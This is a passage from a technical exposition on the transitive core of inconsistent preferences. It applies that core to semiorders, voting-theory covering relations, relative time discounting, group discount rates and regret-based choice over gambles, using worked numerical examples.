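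The two remaining axioms, inverse and upward consistency, separate the core from two better-known rules, which appear at the end of this section. If we dropped the inverse axiom, we could use the covering relation from voting theory, and if we dropped upward consistency, we could delete every preference that belongs to a cycle.

### Missing comparisons

The theorem assumes that the person has compared every pair of the options under study. It allows for options that the person never saw, which stay out of the ranking. But Nishimura states, without proof, that no rule satisfies all six axioms if the person has compared some pairs and skipped others.

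Suppose someone prefers x to y and y to z, but has never compared x with z. There is no cycle, so the principle of revealed preferences requires the rule to keep both preferences. Transitivity then requires it to place x above z. But this violates prudence, because the person never expressed a preference for x over z.

Here the core's own definition drops both x over y and y over z, even though the two preferences don't contradict each other. For the core to keep x over y, x must be at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. That includes z, but the person has never said that x ≽ z. The core drops y over z for a similar reason. The test for conflicts would keep both preferences, since no third option satisfies y ≽ z ≻ x or y ≻ z ≽ x in either case, but the output would not be transitive because it would lack x over z. The two versions of the definition are equivalent only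 for complete data.

Weakening prudence would let the rule infer x over z from the other two preferences. That may well be reasonable, but the theorem would no longer determine which rule to use. Nishimura describes finding a reliable method for incomplete data as an open question.

### Differences too small to notice

The transitive core works best when people are inconsistent only because they miss small differences, like the coffee drinker with a threshold of 10 grains. Preferences that follow this threshold model, where x ≽ y whenever u(x) ≥ u(y) − ε, form a *semiorder*.

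The drinker can't tell a cup with 100 grains from a cup with 101, but prefers 100 grains to 111 and is indifferent between 101 and 111. The cup with 111 grains therefore conflicts with ranking 101 at least as high as 100. No cup conflicts with ranking 100 at least as high as 101, so the core ranks the cup with 100 grains strictly higher.

Nishimura proves that this works whenever the options form a continuum, u is continuous, and the values of the options span more than 2ε. The core then places x at least as high as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), so it recovers the whole ranking from choices, without any information about u or ε.

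First suppose that u(x) ≥ u(y). If z ≽ x, then u(z) ≥ u(x) − ε ≥ u(y) − ε, so z ≽ y. If y ≽ z, then u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z) − ε, so x ≽ z. Both of the core's conditions hold.

Now suppose that u(y) > u(x). We need an option z that conflicts with placing x at least as high as y. If u(x) + ε < u(z) ≤ u(y) + ε, then z is noticeably better than x but not noticeably better than y, so y ≽ z ≻ x. If instead u(x) − ε ≤ u(z) < u(y) − ε, then y ≻ z ≽ x. Some option must have a value above u(x) + ε or below u(y) − ε, because otherwise the values would span less than 2ε, which contradicts the assumption. Since the values form a continuum, at least one of the two kinds of z must exist.

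The coffee example shows why the span matters. If the cups held only 0 to 15 grains, the core would tie all the cups from 5 to 10 grains, because no cup would be sweet enough or plain enough to separate them. Too short a span can make the core tie cups that differ, but it can't make the core put them in the wrong order, because the first part of the proof doesn't use the assumption about the span.

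Bouyssou and Pirlot (2005), in *Following the traces*, present a result that explains why semiorders are special. For complete data, it implies that the core compares every pair exactly when the preferences form a semiorder. Their definition of a semiorder doesn't mention u or ε, and in terms of strict preferences it amounts to two conditions:

- If a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b.
- If a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then every option d satisfies a ≻ d or d ≻ c.

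A threshold produces the second condition because if a is noticeably better than b, and b noticeably better than c, then a and c are more than 2ε apart. No option can then be within ε of both. A strict cycle violates this condition. If a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a, then with a itself as the fourth option, the condition requires a ≻ a or a ≻ c, and both are false.

The core therefore cannot correct every inconsistency that comes from overlooking small differences. From the ornament buyer's strict cycle, for instance, it recovers nothing.

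### The largest set of safe comparisons

We can also arrive at the core without the six axioms. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, describe a person by two relations, one for the comparisons they are sure about and one for the choices they make. Most people are sure they prefer $10 to $5, but might be unsure which of two complicated lotteries is better. The sure comparisons should be transitive, though they may leave out many pairs. The choices cover every pair and may contain cycles.

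The choices should also be *transitive with respect to* the sure comparisons. This means that if someone chooses x over y and is sure that y is at least as good as z, they should choose x over z, even if they are unsure about that choice. The same should hold if they are sure that x is at least as good as y and merely choose y over z.

The sure comparisons are not observable, but the choices limit what they can be. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018) prove in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations* that the transitive core is the largest relation with respect to which the original preferences are transitive. If S is any such relation and places x at least as high as y, then z ≽ x implies z ≽ y, and y ≽ z implies x ≽ z. These two conditions define the core, so the core contains S. The original preferences are also transitive with respect to the core itself, because the two conditions require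 it.

A person's sure comparisons therefore all lie within the core, but the core may contain others too. Nishimura and Ok require that someone who is sure that x is strictly better than y also strictly prefer x when choosing. The coffee drinker is indifferent between 0 and 6 grains, so they cannot be sure that 0 is strictly better and could not have reported that preference, yet the core ranks 0 higher.

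Mathematicians knew this relation as the *trace* long before economists called it the transitive core. Bouyssou and Pirlot date the idea back at least to Luce's work of 1956. The core consists of the comparisons that appear in both of two simpler relations, one for each of its two conditions. R Documentation's *trace* describes a function that computes either relation in R, a programming language for statistics.

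This description also applies to incomplete data. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok show that the largest relation still exists and is transitive, and they use it to build their version of the core for gambles. But the core can discard preferences that nothing contradicts, as when someone has compared x with y and y with z but not x with z.

### Deleting cycles and covering

A more cautious rule than the core deletes every preference that belongs to a cycle, then adds whatever transitivity requires. The core always keeps at least as much as this rule, because no third option can conflict with a preference that belongs to no cycle. The *covering relation* from voting theory is closer to the core. In the version that Nishimura uses, x covers y if x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. This version requires only the second of the core's two conditions.

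The table shows which comparisons each of the three rules keeps. The last row is for 1,000 cups of coffee with 0 to 999 grains of sugar and the drinker who notices only differences of more than 10 grains.

| Data | Transitive core | Deleting cycles | Covering relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cycle of three | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Numbers 1 to 10, with 1 over 10 | 28 of 45 comparisons | Nothing | 28 of 45 comparisons |
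| 1,000 cups of coffee | The full order | Nothing | The full order, except that the 11 best cups tie |

Deleting cycles does badly because long cycles can include preferences that have little to do with the original inconsistency. The preference for 3 over 2 belongs to the cycle 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 10 ≻ 3, although no single option conflicts with it. All 45 preferences belong to some cycle. The same happens with the cups, because a chain of indifferences connects every pair of them.

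Economists have nevertheless proposed a very similar standard. Bernheim and Rangel count x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The 2014 draft applies this test to a person with cyclic preferences who may choose any available option that leads to all the others through a chain of preferences. The test then keeps only the strict preferences that belong to no cycle. This standard is very safe, but for semiorders like the coffee drinker's it ranks no option above another.

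The covering relation differs from the core only when there are ties. In *Uncovered Sets*, Duggan (2011) compares several definitions of covering used by voting theorists. One of them, which Duggan calls "Richelson shading", is the same as the transitive core. Another, "McKelvey covering", also requires that x beat y outright. Duggan shows that all the usual definitions agree when there are no ties, which is why covering and the core give the same result for the numbers from 1 to 10.

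Covering can't separate the cups of coffee with 0 to 10 grains. The drinker finds no cup noticeably better than any of them, so each is at least as good as every other cup, and they all cover one another. The core separates them by also checking which cups are at least as good as each one. For example, the cup with 11 grains is at least as good as the cup with 1 grain, because the drinker can't tell them apart, but it is noticeably worse than the cup with none.

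This example also shows what the inverse axiom is for. Suppose we recorded which cup the drinker liked less, applied the covering relation to those answers, and reversed the result. We would now get a strict order among the best cups and a tie among the 11 worst. The ranking would depend on how we had recorded the drinker's tastes, even though the tastes were the same.

Covering has an advantage when one option is unbeaten. In the earlier triple, A ≻ B and B ≻ C, with A and C tied. Nothing beats A, and covering places it above both of the others. The core leaves A and B uncompared, because C ties with A but loses to B. The core therefore violates voting theory's exclusive Condorcet principle, which requires the choice to come from the unbeaten options whenever there are any. Nishimura defends the core with an election in which A narrowly beats B but divides the voters almost in half, while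 all but one voter rank B first or second. Covering would rule out B, but the core keeps both candidates.

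## How can inconsistent discounting be turned into absolute discount functions?

Nishimura applies the transitive core to choices between dated rewards and proves that it ranks one reward at least as high as another exactly when every discount function in a certain set gives the first at least as high a value. Each of these functions has one fixed weight per date, much as in ordinary economics, even if the person's own choices form cycles that no such function could produce.

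### One weight per date

Economists usually assume *absolute discounting*, in which each prize x has a utility u(x), each date t has a weight δ(t), and receiving x at date t has value δ(t)u(x). So (x,t) ≽ (y,s) exactly when δ(t)u(x) ≥ δ(s)u(y). These preferences are always transitive because each dated reward has a single value.

In *exponential* discounting, δ(t) = dᵗ for some d between 0 and 1, so each period of waiting reduces the value by the same proportion. In *hyperbolic* discounting, for example δ(t) = 1/(1 + kt), each extra period reduces the value by a smaller proportion than the one before.

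Of the two discount functions, only the hyperbolic one can explain Keren and Roelofsma's experiment, where most people chose 100 guilders now over 110 in four weeks but reversed their choice when both sums were delayed by another 26 weeks. An exponential discounter can't make both choices, because they discount the later sum by the same factor, d⁴, relative to the earlier one in both cases. But for a hyperbolic discounter whose utility is proportional to money and whose k is 0.05 per week, 110 guilders in four weeks are worth 91.7 guilders now, which is less than 100, while 110 guilders in 30 weeks are worth 44.0 and 100 in 26 weeks only 43.5. Economists call this person *time-inconsistent*, because after 26 weeks they will prefer the 100 guilders.

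### One factor per pair of dates

The *relative discounting* of Ok and Masatlioglu replaces the weights with a function η of two dates:

(x,t) ≽ (y,s) exactly when u(x) ≥ η(s,t)u(y).

To compare $100 today with $250 in two weeks, for instance, the person multiplies the utility of $250 by η(2,0). The factor in the other direction is the inverse, η(t,s) = 1/η(s,t), so the person can adjust either reward and reach the same result. Nishimura also assumes that η is continuous, that η(s,t) falls towards 0 as s moves further into the future, and that u is continuous and takes every positive value.

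Relative discounting can reproduce the cycle in Ok and Masatlioglu's money example. If utility equals dollars, preferring $200 next week to $100 today requires η(1,0) to be above 0.5. Preferring $250 in two weeks to $200 next week requires η(2,1) to be above 0.8, and preferring $100 today to $250 in two weeks requires η(2,0) to be below 0.4. All three conditions can hold because relative discounting lets us choose the factors separately. Under absolute discounting, each factor is a ratio of two weights, so η(2,0) must equal η(2,1) × η(1,0). The first two conditions then imply that η(2,0) is above 0.4, which rules out the cycle.

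Relative discounting is transitive only if η(s,t) = δ(s)/δ(t) for some absolute function δ. If a person is indifferent between reward x at date t and reward y at date s, and between y at date s and reward z at date r, then u(x) = η(s,t)u(y) and u(y) = η(r,s)u(z). Transitivity requires indifference between x at date t and z at date r too, so η(r,t) = η(r,s)η(s,t). This must hold for any three dates. Setting the last date to 0 gives η(s,0) = η(s,t)η(t,0), and defining δ(t) as η(t,0) turns this into η(s,t) = δ(s)/δ(t). Nishimura concludes that anything that relative discounting explains but absolute discounting doesn't must involve cycles.

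If η also depends only on the length of the wait, the factor for two waits in a row is the product of their separate factors. Ok and Masatlioglu show that only exponential discounting has this property. When a is below 1, Read's formula, exp(−k·Lᵃ), depends only on the length L but is not exponential, so it always produces cycles.

### What relative discounting assumes

The axioms below come from a 2003 draft by Ok and Masatlioglu, who write the model additively, as U(x) ≥ U(y) + φ(s,t). Taking exponentials of both sides gives the version with u and η. Ok and Masatlioglu assume that the person can compare any two dated rewards, and that the person's ranking of prizes paid on the same date is transitive and doesn't depend on the date.

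Three axioms are intuitive. First, money can make up for any delay, so for any reward at one date, some prize at another date is large enough to match it and some prize is small enough to fall short of it. Second, making a prize larger or paying it sooner never makes it less attractive. Third, cycles must involve at least three dates. For example, this rules out preferring $100 today to $150 next week, $150 next week to $120 next week, and $120 next week to $100 today. Ok and Masatlioglu consider such a cycle irrational because the passage of time can't explain it.

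The other three axioms are more technical. One requires people to discount all prizes in the same way. Suppose someone is indifferent between $10 now and $20 tomorrow, and between $30 now and $70 tomorrow. If $20 at some date is as good to them as $70 at a later one, then $10 at the first date must be as good as $30 at the second. Another requires that if a chain of indifferences passes through several dates and returns to the original prize, the same sequence of dates must do so for every prize. The last excludes some mathematical oddities.

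The requirement to discount all prizes alike is the easiest to dispute. In many experiments, people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Economists call this the magnitude effect, and Ok and Masatlioglu accept that such preferences generally violate the requirement.

Choices also don't determine the size of the factors. If we square every utility and every value of η, each comparison has the same result. A factor of 0.8 therefore has meaning only once we fix a scale for utility.

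### Subadditive discounting and similarity

Read's subadditive discounting fits this framework. It requires η(r,t) ≥ η(r,s)η(s,t) whenever r is the latest of the three dates and t the earliest, so people discount a long wait less than they discount its parts in succession. The 2003 draft also claims to cover subadditive discounting, but its inequality is reversed, so it describes someone who discounts the whole wait more than its parts, as in the money example. Relative discounting allows both this pattern and Read's.

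It can also combine cycles with the reversal in Keren and Roelofsma's experiment. In *Discounting and Impatience*, Greco and Rago (2023) rewrite η as a function of when a wait begins and how long it lasts, and assume that the same wait leads to less discounting if it begins later.

Rubinstein proposed a different explanation, in which people follow a short procedure. If one reward is both larger and sooner, they take it. If only the dates seem similar, they take the larger reward, and if only the amounts seem similar, they take the sooner one. If none of these conditions holds, they use some other rule.

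Ok and Masatlioglu show that relative discounting covers many versions of this procedure. For example, someone might ignore any wait of up to a week but discount longer waits by 20% per week. If utility equals dollars, this person prefers $120 in two weeks to $110 next week, and $110 next week to $100 today. But they prefer $100 today to $120 in two weeks, because a two-week wait reduces the value of the $120 to 0.64 × $120 = $76.80.

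### Nishimura's theorem

Fixing any *reference date* r gives each date s a single weight, η(s,r), so η(·,r) is an absolute discount function. It converts every reward into an equivalent at date r. If x at date t is as good to the person as some prize at date r, the utility of that prize is η(t,r)u(x).

Nishimura's theorem is that the transitive core places (x,t) at least as high as (y,s) exactly when

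η(t,r)u(x) ≥ η(s,r)u(y) for every reference date r.

For the first half of the proof, suppose that the core ranks (x,t) at least as high as (y,s), and choose any date r. Since u takes every positive value, there is a prize z with u(z) = η(s,r)u(y), so the person is indifferent between (y,s) and (z,r). By the definition of the core, (x,t) is at least as good as every option that is no better than (y,s), including (z,r). So η(t,r)u(x) ≥ u(z) = η(s,r)u(y).

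For the second half, suppose that the inequality holds for every r. If y at date s is at least as good as some z at date r, then η(s,r)u(y) ≥ u(z). The inequality then gives η(t,r)u(x) ≥ u(z), so x at date t is at least as good as z at date r. Similarly, if z at date r is at least as good as x at date t, then u(z) ≥ η(t,r)u(x) ≥ η(s,r)u(y), so z at date r is at least as good as y at date s. Both of the core's conditions therefore hold.

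If the person's preferences were already transitive, then η(s,r) = δ(s)/δ(r), and all the functions are multiples of δ. They all rank the rewards in the same order, so the core returns the original preferences.

### A three-date example

Suppose that η(1,0) and η(2,1) are both 0.8 and η(2,0) is 0.7. This discounting is subadditive, because 0.7 is more than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The person can choose a reward with a utility of 67 at date 0, 82 at date 1 or 100 at date 2.

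They prefer the reward at date 0 to the one at date 1, since 67 is more than 0.8 × 82 = 65.6. They prefer date 1 to date 2, since 82 is more than 0.8 × 100 = 80. But they prefer date 2 to date 0, since 0.7 × 100 = 70 is more than 67.

The table shows the three absolute functions, scaled so that date 0 has a weight of 1. Scaling a function changes all its values in proportion, so its ranking stays the same.

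| Reference date | Weights of dates 0, 1 and 2 | Value of 67 at date 0 | Value of 82 at date 1 | Value of 100 at date 2 | Ranking of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.8, 0.7 | 67 | 65.6 | 70 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0.8, 0.64 | 67 | 65.6 | 64 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 0.875, 0.7 | 67 | 71.75 | 70 | 1, 2, 0 |

We get the second row from the equivalents at date 1. The weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for date 0, 1 for date 1 and 0.8 for date 2, and dividing them by 1.25 gives 1, 0.8 and 0.64.

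The three rankings don't all agree on the order of any pair of rewards, so the core leaves all three pairs undecided. The rankings have the same pattern as those of the three snack eaters, and a majority vote among them would reproduce the person's cycle. With three dates, a majority vote always reproduces the person's choices. For example, the functions for reference dates 0 and 1 both match the person's choice between rewards at those dates, so only the function for date 2 can differ.

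The core still ranks many other pairs of rewards at these dates. It ranks a reward at date 0 above 100 at date 2 if the earlier reward's utility is above 70, and below it if that utility is below 64. Between those values the core leaves the pair unranked, although the person always chooses the later reward. So in comparisons with 100 at date 2, the core includes all the person's choices of the sooner reward but only some of their choices of the later one.

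The theorem assumes that the person has compared every prize at every date. Suppose the reward at date 0 has a utility of 75 instead of 67. The person now ranks the three rewards consistently, with date 0 first, date 1 second and date 2 third. If these were the only rewards in the data, the core would keep the whole ranking. But the full data also include 67 at date 0, which conflicts with the preference for 82 at date 1 over 100 at date 2. The core therefore puts date 0 first and leaves dates 1 and 2 unranked against each other.

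We could get a full ranking of the original rewards by using only the function for date 0, which ranks the reward at date 2 first, date 0 second and date 1 third. If date 0 is today, this ranking matches every choice between a reward today and a later one, but it overrides the person's choice of 82 at date 1 over 100 at date 2. The other two functions would each override a different choice.

Ok and Masatlioglu can predict the person's choice without removing the cycle. The rewards become available one at a time, and at each date the person either takes the current one or waits. The 2003 draft treats the person at each date as a separate player, who has the same preferences but counts that date as today. At date 1, the player would take the 82, because 100 one period later is worth only 80 to them. The player at date 0 foresees this and takes the 67, because waiting would bring 82 at date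 1, which is worth only 65.6 to them at date 0.

Ok and Masatlioglu prove that a large class of such problems has a solution of this kind. The solution predicts behaviour but doesn't show what is best for the person, who would rather have had the 100 at date 2 than the 67 they got.

### The effect of distant dates

The core can become very cautious when the data include dates far in the future. Under Read's formula with k = 0.14, a = 0.5 and time in weeks, as in the earlier guilder example, someone chooses 9 guilders now over 10 in six weeks, because the wait reduces the value of the 10 guilders to 7.10.

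The person prefers 10 guilders in six weeks to 18.50 guilders in 26 weeks, which is worth 9.89 guilders at week 6. But they prefer the 18.50 guilders to 9 guilders now, since it is worth 9.06 guilders today. Together, these two preferences conflict with the preference for 9 guilders now over 10 in six weeks, so the core drops that preference.

Such a conflict always exists if the horizon is long enough. With a reference date one year after the later payment, the six-week difference reduces the later sum by only about 5.5%, and the reduction shrinks towards zero as the reference date moves further from the payments. So with Read's formula and an unlimited horizon, the core never ranks a smaller, sooner sum above a larger, later one, however impatient the person is. It can rank the later sum higher if that sum is large enough.

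If the data covered only the six weeks between the two payments, the core would keep the preference for 9 guilders now. Anyone using the core to judge savings or loans would therefore have to decide which future dates to include, and the answer could depend on comparisons few people ever make.

Nishimura's own example of a cycle has the same feature. Someone discounts exponentially up to a wait of length T and treats every longer wait as if it had length T. Neither reward has a timing advantage when seen from a date more than T after both rewards. The example violates a condition in Nishimura's definition of relative discounting, because the discount factor levels off and never approaches zero. But the theorem still applies because its proof doesn't use that condition.

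### When people disagree about the discount rate

A set of discount functions can also come from several people who are each consistent. Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists which discount rate they would use to evaluate long-term projects. The average answer was 3.96% a year, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. Chambers and Echenique cite this survey in *On Multiple Discount Rates* and add that the US Office of Management and Budget recommends rates from 1% to 7% for projects that affect future generations. A benefit of $1,000 in 100 years is worth about $370 today at 1% and about $1.15 at 7%.

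Chambers and Echenique study several rules for such cases. Under their *Pareto* rule, one project ranks above another only if it has the higher value at every discount rate in the set. For the $1,000 benefit, people with rates from 1% to 7% would all accept a cost of $1 and reject a cost of $400, but would disagree about $100. Chambers and Echenique note the similarity to Nishimura's theorem. In that theorem, however, the functions come from one person's choices and need not be exponential.

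Chambers and Echenique also consider whole streams of utility, whereas Nishimura's theorem is about single rewards. When everyone has the same utility function and compares two single rewards, we need to ask only the most patient and the least patient person. If both prefer the later reward, so does everyone in between.

This fails for streams. Consider a project that adds 45 units of utility now, subtracts 140 at date 1 and adds 100 at date 2. With a discount factor d per period, its net value is 45 − 140d + 100d². This is 5 when d is 0.4, −4 when d is 0.7 and 2.25 when d is 0.95. The most and least patient people approve of the project, while someone between them rejects it.

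Everyone with a discount factor d between 0 and 1 agrees that some changes are improvements. Moving one unit of utility from tomorrow to today adds 1 − d to total discounted utility, which is never negative. Taking two units from tomorrow and giving one to today and one to the day after tomorrow adds 1 − 2d + d², or (1 − d)², which is also never negative. The next change in the series adds (1 − d)³, and so on. A 2016 version of *On multiple discount rates* proves that every unanimous improvement is a sum of such changes, some of which may start at later dates, or a limit of such sums. *The Pareto Comparisons of a Group of Exponential Discounters* (2020) gives the corresponding result for narrower ranges of discount factors.

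A group could vote on choices where its members disagree. If everyone has the same utility function, majority voting over single dated rewards produces no cycles. The people who prefer the later of two rewards are always those whose patience exceeds some level, so the majority agrees with the person of median patience. But Jackson and Yariv (2011) show in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that when the choice is between streams of rewards, any voting rule that respects unanimity and doesn't simply follow one person produces cycles, unless the available streams are severely restricted.

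Three people and three streams are enough for a cycle under majority voting.

| Stream | Date 0 | Date 1 | Date 2 | Value if d = 0.4 | Value if d = 0.7 | Value if d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 0 | 100 | 77 | 110 | 151.25 |
| B | 16 | 140 | 0 | 72 | 114 | 149 |
| C | 0 | 160 | 0 | 64 | 112 | 152 |

Of the three people, the least and most patient prefer A to B, the two least patient prefer B to C, and the two most patient prefer C to A. Requiring unanimity leaves all three streams unranked. Averaging the three people's values for each stream would put A first, B second and C third.

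Averaging always gives a complete ranking, but it makes the group time-inconsistent. Jackson and Yariv illustrate this with a couple, Constantine and Patience, who have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 per day. Suppose each can receive 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow. The total is 20 for today and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 for tomorrow, so they choose today. If both options are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they choose to wait. Their joint choice reverses without either of them changing their mind, because Constantine gives later dates so little weight that Patience's preferences count for more.

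This present bias isn't limited to averaging. Jackson and Yariv prove that when people's discount factors differ, any collective utility function that respects unanimity and doesn't follow just one person is time-inconsistent. In their laboratory experiments, about three quarters of the subjects who chose for people with different discount factors showed a present bias, and less than 2% were time-consistent.

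*Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) extends the result on averaging to people who already become more patient about distant dates. If we can rank their discount functions by how quickly impatience declines, impatience declines faster in the average than in the lowest-ranked function. Governments differ on whether public discount rates should decline in this way. According to Webb, an economist at the University of Manchester, US public institutions use constant rates, while various European ones use declining rates.

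Chambers and Echenique also consider a pessimistic rule, which ranks each stream by its lowest value under any discount factor in the set. They first rescale the values so that a constant stream is worth the same at every discount factor. Like averaging, this rule gives a complete ranking.

Unanimity avoids both the cycles and the reversals, but only by leaving options unranked when Constantine and Patience disagree. Constantine prefers 10 units today to 15 tomorrow, Patience prefers the reverse, and they disagree in the same way if both options are delayed by a day or a year. Jackson and Yariv's theorem doesn't apply because an incomplete ranking has no collective utility function.

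Jackson and Yariv suggest that one person may also behave like a group, with several motives that discount the future differently. Nishimura's theorem constructs one function for each reference date, whether the cycles come from competing motives or from ignoring short waits, so it doesn't support reading the set of functions as a list of the person's motives.

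## What changes when the options are gambles?

When the options are gambles, even a transitive ranking can violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. In this theory, each prize has a utility, and a gamble's value is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by the probability of each prize.

A ranking that follows this rule must satisfy the *independence axiom*. Suppose gamble p is at least as good as gamble q, and each is mixed with a third gamble r, so that the person gets p (or q) with probability λ and r otherwise. The axiom requires the mixture with p to be at least as good as the mixture with q. The usual argument for this is that the choice between p and q makes no difference when the person ends up with r. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any complete and transitive ranking that satisfies this axiom and a continuity condition is an expected-utility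 ranking. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof.

Transitivity alone doesn't guarantee independence. Suppose someone values a chance p of winning a prize at p/(2 − p) times the prize, which gives extra weight to certainty. To them, $50 for sure is worth 50 and an 80% chance of $70 is worth 46.7, so they take the $50. Now suppose they receive the option they choose only if a coin lands heads. Their options become a 50% chance of $50, worth 16.7, and a 40% chance of $70, worth 17.5, so they switch. Every gamble has a single value, so the preferences are transitive and the transitive core keeps them all. But expected utility can't explain both choices, because the coin toss halves the expected utility of both options and leaves their order unchanged.

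### Regret

Loomes and Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982 to explain this and other departures from expected utility. In their theory, people anticipate how they will feel when they learn what the other option would have given them. Nishimura uses a version in which x ≽ y exactly when

p₁Q(u(x₁) − u(y₁)) + … + pₙQ(u(xₙ) − u(yₙ)) ≥ 0.

Here pᵢ is the probability of state i, and Q converts a difference in utility into regret or rejoicing. Q treats gains and losses symmetrically, so Q(−a) = −Q(a). When Q is strictly convex for positive differences, doubling a difference more than doubles its effect. If Q were linear, the theory would reduce to expected utility.

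Nishimura's example of a cycle has three equally likely states and the utilities below.

| State | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose Q squares each difference and keeps its sign. The differences between x and y are 2, −1 and −1, which become 4, −1 and −1. The total is positive, so the person prefers x to y. By the same arithmetic, they prefer y to z and z to x. The numbers are the same as for the three boxes of ornaments, with states in place of colours. The cycle is also the same, although the ornament buyer ignored small gaps and this person only gives them less weight.

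All three gambles give utilities of 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, so someone who looked only at the probabilities of the prizes would be indifferent between them. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) prove in *Transitive regret* that regret-based preferences are intransitive unless they follow expected utility. The first step of their proof is that transitive regret preferences must be indifferent between gambles with the same distribution. Chang and Liu (2024) showed in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* that this step fails as stated because it didn't require completeness. A relation that ranks nothing is transitive but has no indifferences. Bikhchandani and Segal added completeness to the step in *Errata*. Their main theorem had already assumed it.

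The transitive core keeps x over y whenever x is at least as good in every state. Replacing y with x then cannot lower any term in the sum, so x does at least as well as y against any third gamble. Nishimura notes that the core also keeps some comparisons in which neither gamble is better in every state, but leaves a full description open. No general answer seems to have appeared since.

With three equally likely states and the squared differences used above, the core ranks x at least as high as y exactly when x's advantages over y in every pair of states add up to at least zero. So x can be worse in one state if it is better by at least as much in each of the other two.

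Suppose x is worse than y by e in state 1 and better by at least e in states 2 and 3, and some z ties with y. The signed squares of the differences between y and z add up to zero, so the difference in state 1 can't be larger than the other two combined. A small step from y towards x changes each signed square in proportion to the size of the difference. The loss in state 1 is therefore no larger than the combined gains in states 2 and 3, so x never loses to z.

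If the condition fails, the core can drop a preference that looks very safe. Suppose y has a utility of 10 in every state and x has utilities of 8, 11 and 20. The person strongly prefers x to y, because the signed squared differences are −4, 1 and 100. But a gamble with utilities of −50, 70 and 10 ties with y and narrowly beats x, which conflicts with the preference for x over y. Extreme gambles have the same effect here as very distant dates did for discounting.

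### When a group disagrees about probabilities

Lehrer and Teper (2011) study a group whose members have the same utility function but different beliefs. The group ranks gamble f at least as high as gamble g whenever at least one member expects at least as much utility from f as from g. Lehrer and Teper call such preferences *justifiable*.

Suppose one member of a group thinks the chance of rain is 40% and the other thinks it is 60%. Option f gives a utility of 52 and g gives 50 whatever the weather, while h gives 100 if it rains and 0 otherwise. Both members prefer f to g. But h has an expected utility of 40 for one member and 60 for the other, so the group is indifferent between h and f and between h and g, which creates a mild cycle like the coffee drinker's.

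Nishimura proves that the transitive core of justifiable preferences is unanimity, so the core ranks f at least as high as g exactly when every member of the group does. Suppose every member ranks f at least as high as g. If the group ranks some h at least as high as f, then some member does too. That member therefore ranks h at least as high as g, and so does the group. The core's other condition holds for the same reason, so unanimity is sufficient for the core ranking.

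Suppose that one member strictly prefers g to f. We can improve f slightly in every state, by so little that this member still prefers g. The group then ranks g at least as high as the improved f, and strictly prefers the improved f to the original. Together, these two rankings conflict with ranking f at least as high as g.

In the rain example, the core ranks f above g and leaves h unranked against both. This result depends on the data including many other options. With only f, g and h, the core would place h between the other two, like the middle cup of coffee, even though the members disagree about h.

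We can apply the core without knowing what the group's members believe, because it requires only the group's choices. The two relations can also describe one person. *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2018) uses one relation for a person's judgements about their own well-being and another for how they choose.

### The rational core

The unanimous ranking satisfies independence because every member's ranking does. For other preferences, we may have to impose independence separately. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok define the *rational core* as the largest part of a preference relation that satisfies independence and with respect to which the original preferences are transitive.

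If we asked only for a transitive part that satisfies independence, there might be no largest one. For example, we could keep any one of the preferences in a strict cycle of three options, but not two.

Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok prove that we can find the rational core in two steps. We first take the transitive core, then take its *independent part*, which they call the affine core. The second step keeps the ranking of p over q only if every mixture of p with a third gamble ranks at least as high as the same mixture of q.

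The independent part of the transitive core satisfies independence and lies within the core, so it meets both requirements. Conversely, any relation that meets both requirements must lie within the core, because the core is the largest relation with respect to which the original preferences are transitive. Since the relation also satisfies independence, it must lie within the core's independent part.

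Reversing the two steps can give a very different result. In Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok's example, someone has a best guess about the probabilities of the states but also considers other beliefs. Each belief carries a penalty that grows with its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best guess. The person ranks x at least as high as y if, under some belief, x's expected payoff is at least y's plus the penalty.

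With two states and a best guess of 50% each, this condition means that x ≽ y exactly when the average of exp(d₁) and exp(d₂) is at least 1, where d₁ and d₂ are how much more x pays than y in states 1 and 2. Suppose y pays 10 in both states, and x pays 9 in state 1 and 15 in state 2. The person is indifferent between x and y. They are also indifferent between y and an option z that pays 9.3 in state 1 and 20 in state 2, but they strictly prefer z to x. The transitive core therefore doesn't rank x above y. In general, it ranks one option above another only if the first pays at least as much in every state. This ranking already satisfies independence, so the second step doesn't change it.

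Suppose we take the independent part first. Mixing means averaging the payoffs in each state. If we mix both options with a large share of a third, the difference between their payoffs shrinks, but the cost of each belief stays the same. The comparison then depends only on the best guess. The independent part therefore ranks all options by their average payoff under that guess, and the transitive core leaves this ranking unchanged. It places x, which averages 12, above y, which averages 10. This conflicts with the person's original choices, which rank y at least as high as z and z strictly above x.

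Economists also use the independent part by itself. For example, *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) applies it to a ranking of gambles by complexity.

### A set of utility functions

Like the core for dated rewards, the rational core usually corresponds to a set of functions that must all agree. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok prove that it ranks p at least as high as q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every function in the set. The theorem requires continuous preferences and a compact set of prizes, such as an interval of money amounts that includes both endpoints. It also requires that whenever p ≽ q, a slight change to p can make it better than everything close to q, and a slight change to q can make it worse than everything close to p.

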